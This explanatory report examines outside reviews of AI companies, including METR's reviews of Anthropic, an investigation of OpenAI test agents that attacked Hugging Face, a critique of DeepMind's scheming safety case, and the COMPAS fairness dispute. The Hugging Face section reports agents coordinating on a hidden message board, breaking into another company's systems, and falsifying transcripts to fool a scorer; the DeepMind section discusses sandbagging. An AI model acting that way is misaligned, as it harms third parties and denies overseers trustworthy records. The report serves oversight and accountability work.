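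The safety argument is plausible for details of how Anthropic trains its models, but it doesn't make the public version easier to check. Readers can examine the published argument from benchmark scores, including its interval and alternative assumptions. They have much less information for judging whether AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration or whether anything will slow it down.

METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. Giving METR more evidence would therefore not resolve every doubt. Other experts might reach a different conclusion from the same documents, which is a reason to let more than one group see them.

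Redaction had been less of a problem in METR's earlier work. In October 2025, METR had found Anthropic's few redactions reasonable. In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered AI agents at four companies, it said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. Anthropic redacted far more in November, when the review concerned the speed of its research, which was more valuable information to competitors.

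### How independent was METR?

Anthropic also decided what METR could see. It refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and some topics were excluded from the interviews from the start. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. They probably knew the most about how to measure the acceleration, but they were also well placed to influence how METR understood it.

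METR replied that Anthropic had shared much more than METR expected and that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. McCandlish likewise wrote that the reviewers had "complete independence" to reach their own conclusions. Both statements can be true without fully answering the objection, because a reviewer who is free to reach any conclusion can still be misled by missing information.

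The terms also varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR that October, examined another part of the August report. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. The company could redact their review or veto its publication, in which case the public might never have heard of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

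A reviewer that depends on a company's invitation might also soften its criticism to be invited back. METR's case offers some evidence against this. In May 2026, METR told Anthropic that a central part of the company's risk report did not support its conclusion, and three months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. This is reassuring about Anthropic's conduct in 2026, but it would not protect METR if the company changed its mind.

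Social ties are harder to assess than financial ones. AI safety is a small field, and people who review a company may have friends, former colleagues or possible future employers there. METR refuses payment, but that doesn't remove any sympathy arising from these ties. METR's best defence is that it has published its disagreements with Anthropic and disclosed that its own staff did not all agree about the acceleration.

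Bias could also have raised METR's estimate, since many people in the field already believed that AI would soon speed up its own development and might have accepted evidence of this too readily. But according to thezvi, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its estimate does not seem to have simply confirmed what it already believed.

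## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly concerned harm that had not happened, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. In its first account, OpenAI said the agents had been trying to get the solutions to a test, but did not say how many agents were involved. In August, three outside investigators reported that about 700 agents had taken part, and that stealing solutions was probably not their main aim.

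An agent here is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own record of what it did. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, with no direct connection to the internet.

### What the companies said at first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know whose model was used in the attack. It did not say how many agents were involved, which would be hard to work out from a victim's logs.

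OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, attributing the attack to "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (OpenAI, 2026). It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions from its database. A week later, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was an internal research prototype, but it still did not say how many agents had been involved.

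In late July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its summary refers to "the agent" throughout and describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test solutions, so readers at that point could reasonably have pictured a single agent. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, reprinted the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the American law against hacking.

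OpenAI itself corrected that impression on 5 August, when two of its staff told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, as SC Media (2026) reported. According to the chronology Willison (2026) drew up from the talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes in May, and in early July their activity caused an outage in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI deleted the messages and believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but the agents had a new message board within days.

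### Six days at OpenAI

By then, OpenAI had already let in three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models, in this case worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

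The investigators worked mainly from transcripts, which record an agent's actions and the reasoning the model writes out as it works. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the main message board between 7 and 13 July. The second set was better evidence because its selection depended less on OpenAI's view of what had happened. The two sets overlapped, and together they contained about 1,300 different transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

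To check for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but small gaps in many transcripts meant they could read only a little over 90 per cent of it. They could not detect this way any messages that agents had deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. They thought such deletions unlikely but could not rule them out.

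The investigators could not question the prototype, which OpenAI had shut down, or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, or whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. They also left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could therefore establish much of what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

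### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI and the investigators both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI had drawn on the investigators' work for its report, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's text. The table compares the two reports with OpenAI's statement of 21 July.

| | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 26 August | Outside investigators, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | None given | No total in its account of the attack | About 1,200 in contact, about 700 in the attack |
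| Aim of the attack | To get test solutions | To find or steal solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Falsified records | Not mentioned | Attempts, none of which affected the logs its graders and monitors see | False entries in about 7 per cent of transcripts |
| Discovery | Its security team found the activity | An alert six days after the attack, and earlier warnings | Out of scope |

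The independent reviewers supplied the number of agents involved. By their account, the main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it would help the other agents.

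The 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Most agents stayed out because they were not on the board, so a low overall rate of misbehaviour would be weak evidence of how agents behave once they can communicate.

It is harder to say how much more dangerous 700 agents were than one. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which a lone agent could not have done. But Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents had not found a general way to fool the test's scoring by the end of the period.

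The outsiders also clarified that the prototype was mostly responsible for the attack. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of it, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's report likewise concluded that the prototype had driven the attack.

The investigators also found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. The investigators did not know why these agents had stopped. OpenAI had credited Hugging Face in July with detecting and stopping the activity, but the unexplained shutdown may have done as much to end the attack as Hugging Face did.

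### What the agents were after

The investigators inferred from the agents' messages and written reasoning that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer code for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. Under their instructions, however, they would fail if they had not obtained the code by exploiting a particular flaw, and they expected the scorer to check this by reading their transcripts. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that nearly all of the agents' effort then went into convincing the scorer.

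According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents could have got full marks by just handing in the codes, so the attack was unnecessary even as a way of cheating.

OpenAI's technical report kept to the earlier explanation that the attack was an attempt to find or steal solutions. Hugging Face reported that the agents had read five customer datasets whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test. Those datasets could have held answers, clues about scoring, or both, so they do not show whether that explanation is correct.

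The investigators' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the codes kept going. They described it only as the main motive among several. One of the most active agents, for example, also wrote that Hugging Face's systems might let it replace its impossible task with an easier one.

The difference affects what OpenAI needs to fix. If agents attack other companies to steal answers, hiding the answers better might be enough. If they do so to deceive the grader, OpenAI also has to ask whether it can trust its records of what they did.

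### Records that the agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent appeared to take one action while taking another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. They looked for subtler examples and found none, but acknowledged that a good enough falsification might be undetectable.

At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around half under a looser definition. Whenever an agent gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not a person. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

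But OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two could be consistent if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI was not counting small tests. Neither report resolves the question.

OpenAI needs to resolve it because its plan to prevent another incident relies heavily on monitoring. Reassuringly, the agents did not seem inclined to alter their written reasoning, in which they often discussed their deceptions openly. OpenAI promised to monitor this reasoning more closely.

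### What OpenAI admitted without help

OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts about its conduct. In July, it had written that its security team discovered the activity internally. The team did receive an alert on 19 July, but it concerned an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the two incidents on 20 July, after finding stolen Hugging Face credentials and learning that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them.

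There had also been earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI paused its cyber tests, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the communication between agents meant.

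Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this failure. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It had hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its key findings, but METR and Redwood had no remit to check its account of these signals.

They also had no remit to check two claims about future risk. OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. There is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

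The combination was unexpected, but the same report gives reasons to doubt that it is rare. OpenAI's own training had made each part of it more likely. OpenAI wrote that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. It had trained the prototype to persist and to work with other agents, both useful in a product. It also found that probing of off-limits systems had increased during one of the training runs behind the prototype.

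OpenAI also claimed that its commercial products are much safer than the models in the test, which ran without the usual safeguards. In a new test, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Wijk and colleagues thought the usual filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but they did not test this. Even if OpenAI is right, the result gives little reassurance about research models that run without those safeguards, as the attacking agents did.

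### How far to trust the investigation

The report's most obvious weakness is that OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers therefore lost much less to redactions than they did in METR's November report on Anthropic.

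The limits on the investigation's scope did more damage. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only about a week of events and had left the prompt it gave the agents out of its own report. The investigators partly filled this gap by describing the instructions, but they could not trace the agents' behaviour back to training, where it began, according to OpenAI's report.

The question of METR's independence, which arose over its reviews of Anthropic, also applies here. The investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they disclosed that this had influenced their judgement in drafting it and negotiating redactions. They also disclosed that they had changed the tone and emphasis in places after comments from OpenAI. They stood by their conclusions, and their disagreement with OpenAI over motive suggests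 that they had not simply adopted the company's account.

A less familiar problem was that AI did most of the transcript reading. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for the three investigators to read in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist in another. One agent's description of an attempt to change Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the attacking agent had disguised what it was doing. The investigators noticed no lies from the agents they used, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

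Investigators can confirm that agents had the answer codes before the attack by reading a few dated messages. The figure of 700 attackers depends more on this analysis, because somebody or something had to decide which of more than a thousand agents had joined in. It is best treated as an estimate, though any plausible error would still leave hundreds of attackers.

### The response, by date

OpenAI took its first measures before the outside investigation began on 29 July. It started shutting down the ExploitGym test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. Hugging Face deserves more of the credit for these decisions than the investigation does, because its replies on 20 July helped OpenAI recognise that its own agents were responsible.

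On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause came eight days before the investigators' findings were published, so their publication could not have caused it. The drafts that the investigators had been sharing privately with OpenAI could have influenced the decision, but the attack alone was enough reason to pause.

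In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, so that effect is *acknowledged*. OpenAI did not credit the investigators with any specific item in its action plan, which included stronger isolation of its research systems and a central process for handling incidents. An effect on those measures is only *possible*, and OpenAI had begun some of them in July.

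Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI called for such rules on 9 September. The investigation is a *possible* but weak influence. A company that has just had a serious accident has other reasons to ask for regulation, such as repairing its reputation and binding its competitors to the same rules.

Around the same time, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The number of attackers made the incident more alarming and may have helped prompt the inquiry, but OpenAI's admission that it had missed warnings gave him at least as much to investigate.

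On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. He was responding to Dario Amodei's call that day to slow down AI development, which most likely prompted the promise. The August investigation may also have influenced it, because it had shown OpenAI that outsiders could work on its premises and publish findings it did not agree with. An embedded evaluator might avoid some of the investigation's limits if OpenAI does not confine the evaluator to a particular week or set of questions.

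At the end of September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several leading AI companies, including OpenAI. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The outside investigation therefore had no visible effect on the FTC's decision to open the inquiry, though its findings could still become evidence. In October, a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring covered a subject that the August investigation had left out.

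## Reviews that changed little

OpenAI credited its outside investigators even though they disagreed with the company about why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Three other reviews had much less effect on the organisations they criticised: ProPublica's 2016 analysis of a criminal risk score, a 2025 critique of the safety tests that AI companies publish, and a 2026 review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme.

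### The COMPAS risk score

American judges, prisons and parole boards use risk scores to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. One of the most widely used is COMPAS, made by Northpointe, which is now called equivant. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, the scores come from 137 questions that defendants answer or that staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

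In its own study, Northpointe had reported that COMPAS scored a reoffender above a non-reoffender 68 per cent of the time (much the same measure as the sepsis alarm's AUC). The figure was 69 per cent for white defendants and 67 per cent for Black defendants, so a buyer could reasonably conclude that race made little difference to the score's accuracy.

ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release. They then searched court and jail records for new offences. For their main comparison, they used 7,214 people whom they could follow for two years, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would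 reoffend.

| Broward County, two-year follow-up | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (%) | 51 | 39 |
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend (%) | 45 | 23 |
| Low score, among those who reoffended (%) | 28 | 48 |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score (%) | 63 | 59 |

The third row gives the false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Each group had well over a thousand people, so chance cannot explain a gap that large.

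*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off wrongly and so included too many people who reoffended in its data. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its accusation.

ProPublica made a second claim that is harder to defend. It calculated that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later record. But *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* argues that ProPublica made a wrong assumption about how the score changes with age. After correcting for this, the researchers found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.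 They had to infer the formula from the scores because Northpointe kept its calculations secret.

### How both sides could be right

Northpointe published a 37-page critique of ProPublica's work. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company wrote that it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It argued that a given score meant the same thing for everyone, because about 60 per cent of people with medium or high scores in each racial group reoffended. Three other researchers wrote in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had not shown the score to be racially biased.

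A small example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a tool scores 100 people in each of two groups, and 50 people in group A and 40 in group B will reoffend. It flags 50 people in A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 40 people in B, of whom 24 reoffend. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders. Yet it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in A who do not reoffend (40 per cent) and only 16 of the 60 in B (27 per cent).

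The tool could equalise these rates by flagging another eight harmless people in B. It would then flag 48 people there, and only half of them would reoffend. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take a flag less seriously for members of B, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing for both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this conflict follows from an equation that holds for any such tool:

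False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who do. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the tool makes no mistakes.

The different reoffending rates in Broward account for about three-quarters of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. By the equation, if COMPAS had had the same PPV (61 per cent) and false negative rate (37 per cent) for both groups, it would still have wrongly flagged about 42 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 26 per cent of white ones. Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates without changing the PPV, but COMPAS would then have missed about 52 per cent of Black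 reoffenders and 21 per cent of white ones.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without using a cut-off between low and high scores. They considered three conditions: a score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group, people who do not reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who do. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly, and they can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of those cases. The result also applies to human decision-makers who assign probabilities, so replacing the software with a committee would not avoid it.

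ProPublica accepted that the scores were about equally predictive for Black and white defendants but stood by its findings. In its technical answer to Northpointe, it wrongly claimed that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own figures were 59 per cent for white defendants and 63 per cent for Black defendants. The statistic it cited shows only that a medium or high score raised the odds of reoffending less for Black defendants than for white defendants.

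The proofs do not show which kind of fairness to choose. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's. The choice also depends on what happens to people with high scores. As Chouldechova notes, wrongly rating someone high-risk does harm if it leads to a harsher penalty, but some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help.

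The reoffending rates may also mislead, because ProPublica counted new arrests and charges rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing. Northpointe's defence has the same weakness, since a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still exaggerate how often one of them commits crimes.

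### What happened to COMPAS

On 13 July 2016, seven weeks after ProPublica published, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had considered his COMPAS score, argued that this violated his right to due process. The court disagreed, provided judges observed limits. They may not use COMPAS to decide how severe a sentence should be, and should explain that it is only one of many factors, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). The court cited ProPublica's analysis and required a written warning that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The analysis's effect on that warning is therefore *acknowledged*.

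Judges could still use the score after the ruling. In equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, Northpointe presented the ruling as a victory. The reanalysis had no visible effect on the product or on the company's claim that it was fair.

New York was still using Northpointe's COMPAS tool in late 2024, according to the National Center for State Courts' *About Risk Assessment*. State law requires the parole board to have written procedures for assessing risk. An appeals court has given a prisoner a new hearing after he complained that the board had not used COMPAS in his case (New York Appellate Digest's *Parole Board Should Have Used Risk Assessment Instrument*). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1861*, introduced in January 2025, would amend that part of the law.

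Other risk scores have spread too. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory of AI systems includes tools that predict reoffending by federal prisoners, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Michigan planned to start testing new software from the nonprofit Recidiviz in several men's prisons in December 2026, to help decide how strictly to hold each prisoner. State officials say the software will predict the risk of violence about 30 per cent better, but they have not disclosed the data behind that figure, a Russian technology site reported in *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности* (2026).

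### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm inside the company only if it had both stealth, meaning it could avoid detection as well as the best humans, and situational awareness, meaning it understood what it was and how people were using it. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming. The main advantage of this argument is that DeepMind did not have to prove that the model's goals were good,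 which is much harder.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined each step of the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, using Assurance 2.0, a method for checking safety arguments about critical systems. Each first read the case alone, so that the others' opinions would not influence their list of concerns. Together they then separated its claims from the supporting reasoning and evidence, and looked for "defeaters", reasons why a step might fail. They also worked out their own routes to severe harm and wrote three counter-cases, or arguments against relying on DeepMind's conclusion.

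The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. Starting with that aim biases the verdict, but it helps reviewers find faults, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

The most damaging criticism concerned DeepMind's first premise, that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. Barrett and colleagues found that only a short paragraph supported this, and offered two counterexamples in which the damage required no exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

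The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents show that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls. A model that made such a change on purpose might not need to hide for long. Both incidents were accidents, however, so they do not show that a saboteur could have done the same. CrowdStrike is the better example because the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was too small to qualify.

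The second premise depended on whether poor test results showed that Gemini lacked the abilities. The reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if it lacked them than if it had them. Suppose a model without an ability fails a test 95 per cent of the time, but a model with the ability fails 60 per cent of the time because the test is too narrow. Failure is only about 1.6 times as likely without the ability, so it is weak evidence that a model lacks it. The reviewers thought such numbers too subjective to publish and gave verbal grades instead. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

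They also objected that DeepMind had not proved that the model was not sandbagging. Proof is probably too much to ask, but the objection is especially relevant to a test of stealth, because a model good enough at hiding its abilities could fail on purpose and get the same results as a model without those abilities.

DeepMind also did not define "severe harm" or say whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to its own researchers or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not explain what would make the safety case expire, even though developers are likely to increase models' situational awareness because it makes them more useful.

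Whether these gaps matter depends on the document's purpose. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. If it was research, DeepMind had less reason to supply a full risk assessment, though the weakness in the first premise would remain.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The review's main text includes no reply to the criticisms. The review came out in April 2026, too late to affect the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had no visible effect on DeepMind's argument. Barrett and colleagues praised the company for publishing a case clear enough to criticise, and described its shortcomings as typical of the field.

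### The missing step in companies' test reports

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew conclusions about safety from test results. He runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety. His main complaint was that the companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, showed that the models were safe.

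OpenAI, for example, tested its models' hacking ability and claimed that they did not have dangerous capabilities. One reason it gave was that they could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which involve exploiting a security flaw to find hidden text. But OpenAI's Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of these challenges without using the internet.

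OpenAI's argument was incomplete because it did not say what score would make it consider a model dangerous, or why. A score of 70 per cent is somewhat reassuring if people who carry out serious attacks typically solve 95 per cent of the challenges, but alarming if they typically solve 50 per cent.

OpenAI's second reason was that its models could not break into realistic simulated networks unless someone gave them the solution code. This might have been enough if a dangerous model would have to pass both kinds of test, but OpenAI had not explained how it weighed the two kinds.

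Stein-Perlman also argued that companies made their models look weaker than they were by testing them badly. On one set of hacking tests, other researchers raised the score of a Meta model from 5 to 100 per cent. Meta was still right that the model was not dangerous, but its test result did not support that conclusion. DeepMind changed its score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. A model that solves a task in 15 per cent of independent attempts will solve it at least once in eight attempts about 73 per cent of the time. The higher figure is fairer only if a user can easily recognise the successful attempt.

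The companies do not appear to have replied. One reader defended high thresholds, arguing that the tests did not require models to remember much over a long project or to learn as they worked, so a high score could overstate how useful a model would be to an attacker. That is a plausible justification, but the companies had not given it in their reports. Reed and colleagues found the same omission in the companies' reports on chemical and biological tests.

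"AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing", a follow-up post from August 2025, fits the stronger biological safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted that year. Anthropic had already adopted its safeguards when Stein-Perlman wrote the original post. It is possible that he influenced OpenAI's decision in July, but rising test scores were a stronger reason. He doubted that test results had much effect on what companies did.

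### Why the effects were weak

The table compares five possible explanations. Because these three reviews had unusually weak effects, they can rule out an explanation more easily than confirm one.

| Possible explanation | COMPAS | DeepMind's safety case | Companies' test reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute over values | Yes, over which errors matter | Partly, over how much proof is enough | Partly, over how much proof is enough |
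| No access to data | Outcomes available, formula secret | Mostly published material | Published material only |
| No threshold at stake | None existed | Existed, but the review did not show that the model had reached one | Existed, but companies did not tie them clearly to scores |
| No regulator with power | A court could have banned its use in sentencing | None took part | None took part |
| Little press | No, national coverage | Probably | Probably |

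Publicity was clearly not enough to make developers change their products. COMPAS received far more of it than Epic's sepsis alarm, yet Northpointe stood by COMPAS while Epic replaced its model. Lack of data is also a poor explanation for Northpointe's response, because the company used ProPublica's data to defend COMPAS. Access to the formula might have settled whether the software treated similar people differently, but not which errors were worse.

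COMPAS best fits the description of a dispute over values. Its developer, Northpointe, could accept almost every number in ProPublica's table and still call the product fair. Optum couldn't defend its score that way, because hospitals used it to find the sickest patients and nobody argued that they should look for the most expensive ones instead. Optum could also predict illness without making its score mean different things for Black and white patients, whereas Northpointe would have had to give up one kind of fairness to get another.

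Courts had the power to restrict COMPAS, but they were also its customers. A judge who doubted the score could give it less weight without banning its use. For the federal courts, the US Sentencing Commission could at least have studied bias in risk scores, as Attorney General Eric Holder had asked it to, but in 2016 it told ProPublica that it was not doing so.

A better explanation for the other two reviews is that the companies faced no immediate consequence for ignoring them. Righetti also had only published material when he criticised OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, but he asked for specific missing scores, which OpenAI could supply in its next report. Barrett and colleagues asked for much more, including a model of how Google would use Gemini and a full assessment of the risks. DeepMind had already released the model, and no regulator was waiting for an answer. Stein-Perlman's request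 was easier to meet, but if a company named the score at which it would consider a model dangerous, outsiders could more easily show later that one of its models had reached that score.

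## Hypothetical cases: what current law would do with an outside finding

By December 2026, the European Commission and California's attorney general could fine a developer over some of the faults that outside reviewers find, and New York and Illinois would soon be able to do the same. None of their laws requires an official to act on an outsider's finding, so the response depends largely on what the finding shows. In the three hypothetical cases below, a reviewer spots a faulty conclusion in a public document, a developer redacts an evaluator's evidence, and a government test contradicts the developer's own.

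### The four laws in December 2026

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Under the timetable in the 2024 text, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

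Article 90 of the Act allows the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, to send the Commission an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. It can demand documents from the developer with or without an alert (Article 91), test the model or appoint experts to do so (Article 92), and request that the developer reduce the risk or withdraw the model (Article 93).

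The three state laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

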